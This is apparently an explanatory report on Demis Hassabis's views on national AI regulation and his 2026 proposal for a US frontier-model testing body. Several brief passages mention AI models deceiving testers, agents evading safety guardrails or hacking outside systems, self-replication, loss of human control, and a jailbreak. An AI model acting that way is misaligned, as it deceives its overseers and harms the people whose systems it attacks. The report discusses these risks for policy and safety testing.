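# Demis Hassabis on national AI regulation in the UK, EU and US

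## Hassabis's position and how the UK, EU and US regulate AI

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence researcher who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and led it until August 2026, for most of that time as part of Google. He speaks often about how governments should regulate AI. His remarks on British and European rules have been short, but in July 2026 he published a detailed proposal for a US organisation that would test the most capable AI models, including his own company's, which would have to submit to the tests before releasing them.

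Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Hassabis kept it in London. *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes him explaining that Britain had talent the Americans were overlooking, and that the people who make AI "shouldn't just be from 20 square miles of the U.S." He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, so ministers meet him as an eminent scientist as well as an executive. He has had ties to British governments of both main parties. The Conservatives made him an adviser to the Office for AI in 2018, and he attended their international AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. In December 2026, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (McElroy, 2026) carried a photograph of Hassabis with the King and the Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham.

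On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the unit's chief technology officer, took over daily operations. Hassabis still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery business. In a message to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he wrote that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture". Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, wrote that the new role would let Hassabis work full-time on shaping the future of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that the change came when Google's next flagship model was months late and several senior researchers had left for rivals.

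Hassabis made nearly all of his public statements on regulation before the August change, as chief executive of a company that the rules would bind. He still has an interest in the outcome, since he remains a senior Alphabet executive and advises Pichai on what his note called "strategic and global AGI matters". This doesn't show that he is insincere, but it is a reason to ask how much each of his suggestions would burden Google and how much it would burden Google's competitors. Google also has its own positions on AI law, which Hassabis's remarks don't necessarily reflect.

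### Rules for uses and rules for models

Governments can regulate particular uses of AI (application-based regulation) or the models themselves (model-based regulation). Under the application-based approach, if a hospital buys software that reads X-rays, the medical device regulator checks that it does so safely, largely regardless of which AI model it uses. Model-based rules apply to a model because of what it can do, however it is later used. Hassabis's July proposal is model-based. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, a model would count as a "frontier model" if it passed certain benchmarks, and its maker would hand it over 30 days before release for tests of its biological and security dangers, among other things.

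Regulating AI by sector and regulating it by model each miss some risks. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, starts from the point that frontier AI can serve many purposes, whereas older tools performed one task. A regulator of hospitals or banks considers only the uses in its own sector, so a model that could help someone attack a power grid may pass through every sector without anyone being responsible for checking for that ability. Model-based rules close this gap but need a threshold, and a modest model below the threshold can still do a good deal of harm in a badly run benefits office.

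Jurisdiction also explains much of the British position. A British regulator has power over a British hospital, but the companies that build most of the leading models are in the United States and China, which the committee describes as beyond the UK's jurisdiction. A country that buys its frontier models from abroad will therefore find application-based rules much easier to enforce.

### The United Kingdom

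Britain has no general AI statute. In 2023 the Conservative government set out five principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a means of contesting decisions) and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields, using the powers they already had. The principles have no legal force. Labour has kept this arrangement. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, still described AI oversight as sector-based, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026).

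The exception is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that studies models directly. It employs more than 100 technical specialists, who test advanced systems for dangerous capabilities, in some cases before release. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But AISI is not a regulator. It cannot demand a model or stop a release, and it sees only what the companies agree to show it. Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent several weeks working with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access", which suggests that this access is not secure.

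Labour promised firmer rules in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's legislative plans. Ministers undertook to put binding obligations on AI developers, according to City AM's *AI regulation needs to be smarter in the UK, urges Deepmind boss*, published a year later. More than two years after the speech, no such law exists, and the government has not been consistent about whether it should. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given on the same day as his statement, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". A few days earlier, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, had described a government struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

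On 6 December Reynolds opposed an AI law, saying it was "not as easy" as passing one and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. His main reason was access. He told the BBC that Britain would be worse off if it legislated alone and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. Officials had a related fear that a new regulator might lead AISI to lose its early sight of American systems (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). Only days before Reynolds's remarks, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6 had called for testing before release to become the norm.

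Reynolds and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee both worry about Britain's access to AI models. Reynolds fears that Britain would lose access if it passed a law. The committee's report, published on 18 November, warns that without a law there is no guarantee that Britain will get access, that it will hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The report lists ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models or halt their deployment, and the lack of compulsory incident reporting. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, answered Reynolds by arguing that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, according to Constantin.

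There is a little evidence on how regulation affects the release of AI models. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction and takes the figures as a warning. They only partly support her, because Britain had no frontier AI law to cause its 7%, and the EU figure is just four percentage points higher under far heavier rules, which include data protection and competition law as well as AI law. But the figures describe companies' behaviour under existing rules and cannot show how an American developer would respond to a compulsory British test.

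A narrower measure may yet bring some model developers under British law. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in October 2026, protects services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. In September, Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026) reported that ministers were separately exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) then suggested stronger provisions on AI in the bill, including the reporting of near misses, and the government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents the amendment as a way to learn how AI incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow.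 Smith, who opposes the amendment, reads it much more broadly. On Smith's reading, if an energy company relies on a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever in the world it is, and ministers could inspect it, order tests and impose sanctions. That would extend the bill from uses of AI to the models themselves, which is further than Reynolds's remarks suggest.

### The European Union

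The EU has the most complete statute of the three. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it regulates applications, sorting AI systems by the risk of how people use them. It bans a few practices, such as the social scoring of citizens. Providers of systems for "high-risk" uses, which include recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices, must manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. Some lower-risk uses require transparency. For instance, a company must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Most other software has almost no new obligations. The same model can fall into different tiers depending on whether a customer uses it to shortlist job applicants or to suggest recipes.

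This scheme dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and fitted badly with models that have no single purpose, so during the negotiations legislators added separate rules for the models themselves. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. They do this work themselves or hire someone to do it, and do not need official approval before releasing a model.

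On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can now demand information from a provider, run its own evaluation of a model and restrict its availability on the European market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company of Google's size, the 3% limit is higher.

The high-risk rules are taking longer to come into force. They were originally due to apply from August 2026, with an extra year for AI inside products that already had their own safety laws. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for products, partly because the technical standards companies would need to comply were not ready. The proposal did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, so the Commission can already enforce the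 part of the Act that most directly affects Google DeepMind as a developer of models.

### The United States

Congress has passed no general AI statute. Existing federal laws on fraud, discrimination, medical devices and other matters also apply to AI, so the US has a good deal of application-based regulation by default. States have added some laws of their own, and the two states that matter most for frontier models have chosen model-based laws.

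California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European threshold. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws rely on disclosure, so a developer that has published its framework and report may release a model without seeking permission,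 although it could face a penalty for a false statement about the risks.

The US federal government has acted on AI mainly through the president. Executive orders direct federal agencies and need no vote in Congress, so a president can issue or revoke them quickly. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The government can also influence developers without relying on an AI statute. As ITPro reported, it has pressed them to submit their models for testing a month before release, and the White House temporarily banned exports of Mythos and Fable, two models from Google's rival Anthropic, over security concerns.

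## The case for adaptable rules, and his comments on the UK and EU

Hassabis's main complaint about regulation is that it is too slow for AI. He wants governments to regulate the technology with rules they can revise quickly, and he has said so in several countries since 2024, usually in a sentence or two. He explained his view at greater length to the mathematician Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's own podcast, in an episode that Metacast's *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis* (2024) dates to 14 August 2024.

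### The podcast argument

Hassabis told Fry that governments had to be "very nimble and light-footed with regulation" because the technology was changing so fast. He said a law on AI written five years earlier would have dealt with something quite different from generative AI, the systems producing text and images that were widely discussed by 2024. In another five years, he thought, the greatest risks might come from agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and a law drafted around chatbots could miss them.

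Hassabis thought governments should first strengthen the existing rules in fields such as health and transport, and update them for AI "just like they were updated for mobile and internet". Meanwhile, they should make sure they understood frontier systems and could test them. New rules could follow as the risks became clearer, perhaps in a couple of years. He said good tests for dangerous capabilities did not yet exist, and he wanted one for deception first, since nobody could trust a deceptive model's results on the other tests. He also mentioned testing for agency and self-replication.

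Hassabis's advice about health and transport is application-based, but the rest concerns deception and self-replication, which are abilities a model has whichever industry uses it. So even in 2024 he was not asking governments to rely on sector regulators alone. He did not say who would do the testing or whether a company could refuse it.

European experience supports Hassabis's premise about speed. The European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models until August 2026, three years and eight months after ChatGPT appeared. *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister and former Meta executive, called the Act a "dog's dinner" built before ChatGPT. As the title suggests, he was not defending self-regulation by AI labs.

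### Later versions, 2025 and 2026

At the South by Southwest (SXSW) festival in London on 2 June 2025, Hassabis asked for "smart, adaptable regulation". The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’* reports his reason, a shorter version of his podcast argument, that rules have to follow "where the technology ends up going" and the problems that actually arise. But City AM quotes him from the same festival saying that, for something so fundamental, people should try to have "as much foresight ahead of time as you can". There is some tension between waiting to see what problems arise and trying to foresee them. Research and testing might provide the foresight before new rules are made, which is roughly the sequence he gave Fry, but the public would have to rely on companies' good behaviour in the meantime.

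In February 2026 he told the BBC at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that the industry wanted "smart regulation" for "the real risks". The phrase alone commits him to very little, but according to Malay Mail's *Google’s AI boss calls for urgent research into threats* (2026), he named two risks: that malicious people would exploit AI, and that humans would lose control of systems as they became more capable. Both call for attention to the models themselves. When the BBC asked whether he could slow down to give researchers more time, he said his company could contribute but was only one of many participants.

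He developed that last answer at Stanford's business school, in a conversation with the university's president, Jonathan Levin. The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026) dates the talk to 22 May, and McDowell (2026) published the transcript in June. Levin recalled that Hassabis had talked for years about laboratories regulating themselves, and asked whether government should now step in. Hassabis replied that the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by acting selfishly although all would do better by cooperating. A laboratory that spends longer making a model safe loses ground to one that just releases it. He wanted to change this "urgently", and thought some form of government involvement was part of the answer.

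Competitive pressure gave him an argument for mandatory rules. In 2024 he had explained why rules should be flexible, but that argument alone allowed for having hardly any. If careful companies lose ground to their competitors, voluntary restraint will fail even when every executive wants it, and only an outside authority can hold them all to the same standard.

In the transcript in McDowell, Hassabis repeated that regulation was too slow, and said that a rule from two years earlier would be "ancient history". He then gave a second reason for flexibility. Leading scientists, he said, would not agree even on a short list of the checks that AI needs, because the science was not settled. Even a parliament that could pass a law in a week would therefore not know what to put in it. He wanted rules that were "light, fleet-footed" and followed the actual risks, and he thought the leading laboratories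 should probably inform them, since they see new developments first. That suggestion is practical, but it means regulators would learn what is dangerous from the companies they regulate.

Between 2024 and 2026, his reason for wanting flexible rules hardly changed, but he became more specific about which dangers mattered, why companies could not manage them alone, and who should advise the regulator. His answer at Stanford left out the health and transport regulators he had wanted to start with in 2024. He told Levin that he would probably say more later in the year, and in July he published his plan for a US testing body. Almost two years earlier, he had told Fry that new rules might make sense in a couple of years. The plan keeps the idea of adaptability, since the body would regularly update its tests, according to Kobie in *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*.

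### His remarks in Britain

In June 2023 Hassabis appeared at London Tech Week with Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister. He was already advising the government on AI, and he had recently signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to those of pandemics and nuclear war. Davies, in *Google's DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis calls for 'guardrails' in AI*, quotes him as saying that researchers needed to study AI systems for several more years to learn their limits, "and then we can put the right guardrails in place". He thought action on deepfakes could come sooner, and that encrypted watermarks might help to expose them.

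He called this the "precautionary principle", which is an odd label. In environmental law, where the term is most familiar, it usually means that uncertainty about a serious danger is no excuse for delaying protection. Hassabis used it to recommend care by developers, followed by research and then guardrails. A critic could agree with him about the uncertainty and conclude that guardrails shouldn't wait for the research.

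His remarks fitted the government's plans well. Britain was then avoiding direct regulation of the technology and choosing to regulate AI "at point of use", in the words of *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government's response to the consultation on this policy, listed Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the policy's supporters, though this is the ministers' description of Google DeepMind's position. Six months later, Hassabis advised Fry to begin with existing regulators, which suggests that he was sympathetic, but he was not commenting on the British policy.

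Many of his other remarks about Britain concern its influence. The Star's *UK must have global ambition in AI, DeepMind's Hassabis says* (2025) reports that in March 2025 he said the country should use its strengths to affect how the world deploys AI. Silicon UK's *DeepMind’s Hassabis Urges UK To Expand AI Ambitions* adds that he valued the British and French AI summits as ways for Europe to keep a say in the technology. He had been gloomier a month earlier at the Paris summit, where Britain and the United States refused to sign the closing statement. He told Axios that rules work only when most nations agree to them, and that otherwise "you'll get nations competing". The business secretary made a similar objection to a British AI law, but Hassabis was calling for international agreement, not giving Britain a reason to hold back.

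City AM presented his SXSW remarks as an appeal to British policymakers. He said he would "rather we didn't move fast and break things", and he wanted regulation that builds trust and spreads the benefits of AI, "not regulation for the sake of it". In the quoted remarks, he did not ask Parliament to pass or drop an AI bill, so either side of that debate could cite them.

Those pressing for British legislation were more definite, and much of their evidence came from AI uses that were already common. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI and data, warned that Britain risked becoming a "wild west" for facial recognition because its rules on biometric data were too fragmented to make clear whether police use was lawful. City AM cites figures from Liberty Investigates, a journalism unit, showing that police scanned nearly five million faces in 2024 and made more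 than 600 arrests. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones objected to automated decisions about welfare and immigration, which people can do little to challenge. The Conservative peer Chris Holmes introduced a bill to create an AI authority and put principles such as safety and transparency into law.

Hassabis's argument about speed does little to answer these complaints. Police have used facial recognition cameras for years, and Parliament could decide when officers may use them without predicting the next generation of AI. The argument is stronger for frontier models, where the facts change every few months. Supporters of legislation also reject the idea that Britain must give up innovation to regulate AI. Hogg reported in *‘Complete nonsense’ to choose between AI innovation and regulation* that one lawmaker behind an AI safety bill dismissed that choice as "complete nonsense".

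Hassabis returned to the British debate on 1 December 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little or no human instruction. Sina's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Hassabis reposted Burnham's statement on X, supported it, and called for human oversight and for safety standards that change with the technology. The report attributes almost the same sentences to both men, so it is not a reliable source for his exact words. If its substance is correct, his position had not changed since Stanford. That position would not have settled the government's own argument over an AI law, which Reynolds opposed five days later, because ministers can update standards with or without a statute.

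### Agreements with the British government

Google DeepMind's dealings with the British government have relied more on agreements than on law. At London Tech Week in 2023, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. Parliament never made this promise legally binding.

In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and Google DeepMind made a wider agreement to work together on public services, scientific discovery and national AI security, according to Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind chief urges smarter AI regulation*. The company offered British scientists priority access to some of its research tools and planned an automated laboratory for materials science in the UK. The two sides also agreed to explore a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. On security,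 the company would continue its work with AISI, including joint research. The agreement was a memorandum of understanding, which is not normally legally binding.

These arrangements make testing flexible, because AISI can study a model without waiting for Parliament to define one in law, and the two sides can change what they test whenever the technology changes. But enforcement is weak. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a safety pledge it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without publishing details of its safety testing at the time. The company said it was meeting its commitments. The pledge carried no penalty, so a public letter was close to the strongest measure available to the parliamentarians.

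The government wants more from the company than safety tests. Burnham's ministers have set up an AI taskforce, chaired by the former chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance, to transform public services and increase growth, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. A department that hopes to use Google DeepMind's systems in schools has some reason to avoid a quarrel over access for testers. A legal duty would make the arrangement depend less on goodwill on both sides, though this is not evidence that the agreement has softened anyone's judgement.

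### Europe and the AI Act

Hassabis's reported comments on European regulation are few and general. In October 2026 he spoke at an AI summit in Dublin, which Ireland hosted as part of its presidency of the Council of the EU (The Irish Times, 2026). According to *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (The Irish Times, 2026), he said that the right balance was needed between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities, a view that almost any supporter or opponent of the AI Act could express.

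He was more specific about the danger, describing incidents that year in which AI agents hacked outside systems as "early warning shots". The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) reports his view that larger incidents could come within a year or two if security did not improve, and that both governments and companies had to do more. At the same event, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further and called for new laws. He told the industry to get over its aversion to regulation and wanted "safety brakes" that would let people slow or stop an AI system running critical infrastructure.

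None of this shows whether Hassabis thinks the Act is too strict, too weak or badly designed. His argument about speed implies criticism of the 2021 draft, but he could still approve of the rules for general-purpose models that legislators added later.

Google's position is better documented than Hassabis's. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, while others must show this another way. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced on 30 July that the company would sign, which Meta refused to do. In the same announcement he warned that the Act and the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. He objected to departures from existing EU copyright law, to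 steps that might delay approvals, and to requirements that could expose trade secrets.

Walker's objections concern cost and competitiveness, while Hassabis worries that rules will be out of date. Officials can also revise the code far more easily than a statute, which is a feature Hassabis has asked for. Google's signature is weak evidence of his views, because the company had commercial and legal reasons to sign whatever he thought of the Act. Walker's complaints should not be attributed to Hassabis either.

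### Limits of the argument

The AI Act's risk tiers already depend on how a system is used, so a preference for rules about uses is not an objection to the Act. The Act also has separate duties for general-purpose models, which cover the capabilities that Hassabis wanted governments to test. In 2024 he advised governments to update the rules for particular fields and examine frontier systems separately, which in outline resembles the EU's approach more than the UK's. He could only disagree with how detailed the Act's rules are, when legislators wrote them, and how easy they are to change.

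The EU AI Act is less rigid than its reputation suggests. The Commission can change the computing threshold for models with systemic risk and add new high-risk uses without a new statute, although the European Parliament and the member states can block the changes. Legislators can also write duties that do not depend on one kind of technology. For example, a requirement to report serious incidents applies as easily to an agent as to a chatbot. Definitions, thresholds and tests go out of date quickly, but a statute can leave those to a regulator.

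Rules that are easy to revise also have drawbacks. Magnus Brunner, the European commissioner for internal affairs, argues that the Act's "guardrails" build trust, and Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026) describes Europe as trying to attract investment with rules that are stable and the same in every member state. A company planning a product over three years may prefer a strict but predictable rule to a light one that a regulator could soon rewrite. Frequent changes also give elected legislators less time to examine them.

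The British system has the opposite difficulty. Ashurst's *United Kingdom* (2025) lists the regulators for competition, data protection, communications and finance as the main bodies that ministers asked to apply their AI principles. A bank's regulator can ask whether a lending system treats customers fairly, but it has no clear authority to ask whether the underlying model would deceive its testers, and AISI cannot require an answer. If Hassabis is right about which capabilities matter most, better sector rules will not cover them.

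At Stanford, Hassabis said he expected AGI in about 2030, give or take a year. The EU's AI Act became law more than three years after it was proposed, and the Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models for another two. A government that began a similar statute in 2026 might have it in force just as AGI arrived, and one that waited for scientists to agree would probably be late. Slow legislation is a reason to make rules easy to change, as Hassabis argues, but it is also a reason to start early and give a regulator powers before anyone knows exactly how it will need to use them.

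Hassabis gave Fry another reason for acting early when they discussed models that anyone can download. He called publishing such a model a "one-way door", because the company cannot recall it if someone misuses it, whereas it can cut off access to a model running on its own computers. A regulator that adapts after the first serious accident can change the rules for the next model, but copies of the published one will still be in circulation.

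## The proposed US standards body, and federal versus state rules

Hassabis published his plan for a US testing body on 14 July 2026. In the previous six weeks, the federal government had ordered a voluntary system for examining new AI models, then restricted access to two companies' best models by other means.

### The events of June 2026

By May 2026 the Trump administration, which had at first removed federal constraints on AI, was discussing how to vet new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* attributes the change mainly to models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which could find software security flaws extraordinarily quickly. That month the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Google DeepMind, Hassabis's company, had therefore accepted federal testing before he proposed a new body to do it.

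Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework, under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order stated that nothing in this part authorised a compulsory licence or clearance for new models.

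Ten days later the government used export controls instead, telling Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic believed officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, and said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow one. On 30 June the company announced that the government had relaxed the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

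OpenAI accepted a slower launch for its next model, GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI first gave access to about 20 government-approved companies on 26 June. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested the model further, and OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July. According to *Scoop* (2026), a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official denied this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted."

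In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis called the treatment of Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call". He had already spent months briefing the administration, other laboratory heads and European officials about his plan, so the June events explain its timing better than the idea itself. The plan also might not have prevented those events. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government and Britain's AISI in the weeks before launch, and the US government restricted the model anyway. Hassabis does not say that passing his proposed tests would protect a company from an export order.

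### The plan in the July essay

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the United States create a "Standards Body" for the most capable AI models. His main example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private self-regulatory organisation funded by US brokerage firms. FINRA writes and enforces rules for those firms under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Hassabis also wants federal oversight of the standards body, but he doesn't name the agency that would provide it. The AI industry would probably provide most of the funding. The body would need a lot of money because it would compete with the laboratories for researchers and need computing power for large-scale tests.

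In the essay, the board "includes" independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. In the Axios interview, Hassabis described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Industry and government would also have seats. An independent majority is a much stronger safeguard than a few independent members, but Hassabis described one only in the interview.

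The Standards Body would choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and set thresholds on them. A model that passed the thresholds would be a frontier model, and its maker would be a "Frontier Lab". European and Californian law instead use the amount of computation that went into training. Benchmarks are a closer measure of ability, which is what Hassabis cares about, since a developer can sometimes get more ability out of less computation. But they are less convenient, because a company can estimate its computation before training starts, while benchmarks have to be run on a finished or nearly finished model. The essay does not specify who would run them for a developer that has never produced a frontier model.

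At first, Frontier Labs would share their models voluntarily "up to 30 days before release", so sharing a model only a week before release would still fit the wording. The body would also encourage the labs to publish technical details of their models, protect the models from theft, vet important staff and fund enough safety research.

The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk areas. On national security matters, the body would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs, the government's main scientific laboratories. Testers could check whether agents try to get around safety guardrails or show signs of deception. Deception was Hassabis's first priority in 2024, when he found good tests lacking, and he doesn't claim in the essay that they exist now. He also wants the assessments to check for good practice, such as watermarks on AI-generated images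 and reasoning that a human can read.

Hassabis argues for adaptable rules, so the body would revise its tests often, "perhaps quarterly to start", and replace any that had become too easy to show differences between models. The laboratories would help design the first tests. Later, the body should be able to write its own "held-out" tests, which it would keep from the laboratories so that nobody could train a model to do well on those particular questions. That would make the body less dependent on the companies it tests, but Hassabis doesn't say in the essay how long the initial period would last.

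Hassabis writes that once the process had proved "effective and robust", the government could quickly formalize it, and a frontier model would have to pass before its maker could deploy it in the United States. This is the most important step in the plan and the least developed. He does not say who would judge whether the process worked, what score would count as a pass, whether a laboratory could appeal, or where the legal power would come from. Trump's June order does not provide that power. FINRA can discipline brokers only because federal law gives the SEC authority over the industry, so a compulsory AI test would probably need an act of Congress.

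The body could tighten the system if the danger grew, and could even coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". This could offer a way out of the prisoner's dilemma Hassabis had described at Stanford, because the laboratories could slow down together. Competition law might treat a private agreement between rivals to slow down as collusion. Federal supervision might help avoid that problem, although Hassabis does not discuss it.

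He would exempt models below the threshold, such as those from start-ups and universities. But a start-up could become a Frontier Lab by building a good enough model, and he argues that the label would carry prestige.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted all this within "months", ideally with the body at work "before year-end". His reason was that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have today's cyber abilities and pose much graver biological and nuclear threats. Neither the year-end target nor the 18-month estimate is in the essay.

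### A medical chatbot and a foreign open-weight model

If an American start-up trained a modest model to answer patients' questions about their medicines, and it scored well below the benchmark thresholds, the Standards Body would not oversee it. If the chatbot gave someone the wrong dose, the courts would handle the matter, as would the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if the software counted as a medical device. Hassabis's essay does not mention the FDA or any other sector regulator. In 2024 he wanted governments to strengthen the rules in fields such as health, but in the essay he neither repeats nor withdraws that advice.

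Hassabis writes that his framework "could apply" to frontier models whatever their country of origin and whether they are open or closed. A Chinese company's open-weight model, which anyone could download and run, could therefore be covered if it passed the thresholds. It would then go through the same cyber and biological tests whether it was meant for writing software or translating novels.

These cases show how far the plan moves towards model-based regulation. But the plan does not replace application-based rules, because it does not cover whether a chatbot gives good medical advice. If the start-up built its product on a frontier model instead of training its own, the two approaches would complement each other fairly well. The Standards Body would already have checked whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, and the FDA could check what the product told patients.

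The proposal is a worse fit for the Chinese model. During the voluntary stage, its maker could decline to take part. Once the tests were compulsory, the government could perhaps stop American cloud companies from hosting a model that failed them, but publication abroad would still be the "one-way door" Hassabis described to Fry. Hassabis also wants laboratories to fix serious vulnerabilities that appear after release, but the maker of an open-weight model can only publish a fix, not install it on other people's computers.

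Hassabis wants the thresholds to keep pace with what AI can do, which could create another gap. If they rise with the best models, a frontier model from 2026 could be exempt by 2028 while still having all its dangerous abilities, and a company that released a similar model then might have no obligations to the Standards Body. The body could avoid this, without contradicting the essay, by keeping a fixed threshold for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, alongside a moving one for general ability.

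### Washington's response

The administration was already negotiating with AI companies when the essay appeared. On 2 July, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the two sides were discussing benchmarks and timelines for new releases and might announce something within a week.

A few days after the essay, Bloomberg reported on a plan much like Hassabis's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does, according to Bloomberg's story as carried by Claims Journal. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, but Trump had not yet seen it. Hassabis was due in Washington the following week to lobby for his own version. Bloomberg's anonymous sources did not say that Bessent had taken the idea from him,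 and they left the funding, the tests and the SEC's exact role unclear. There was also resistance from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology. He complained that America was "tying itself in knots" over AI while Chinese companies caught up.

Even so, on 23 July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA.

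The voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June came first. Officials had finished it by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and discussed it with the companies at the White House the next day. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that there were no plans to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that it was still secret on 10 September.

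高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the framework applies only to closed models and that officials told the companies they would not ask to test open-weight ones for now. So it leaves out the models that Hassabis most feared would escape government control. The threshold is also classified, so companies can't easily predict whether their next model will qualify. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company could not really refuse to cooperate once the White House saw a model as a national security risk, whatever the framework was called.

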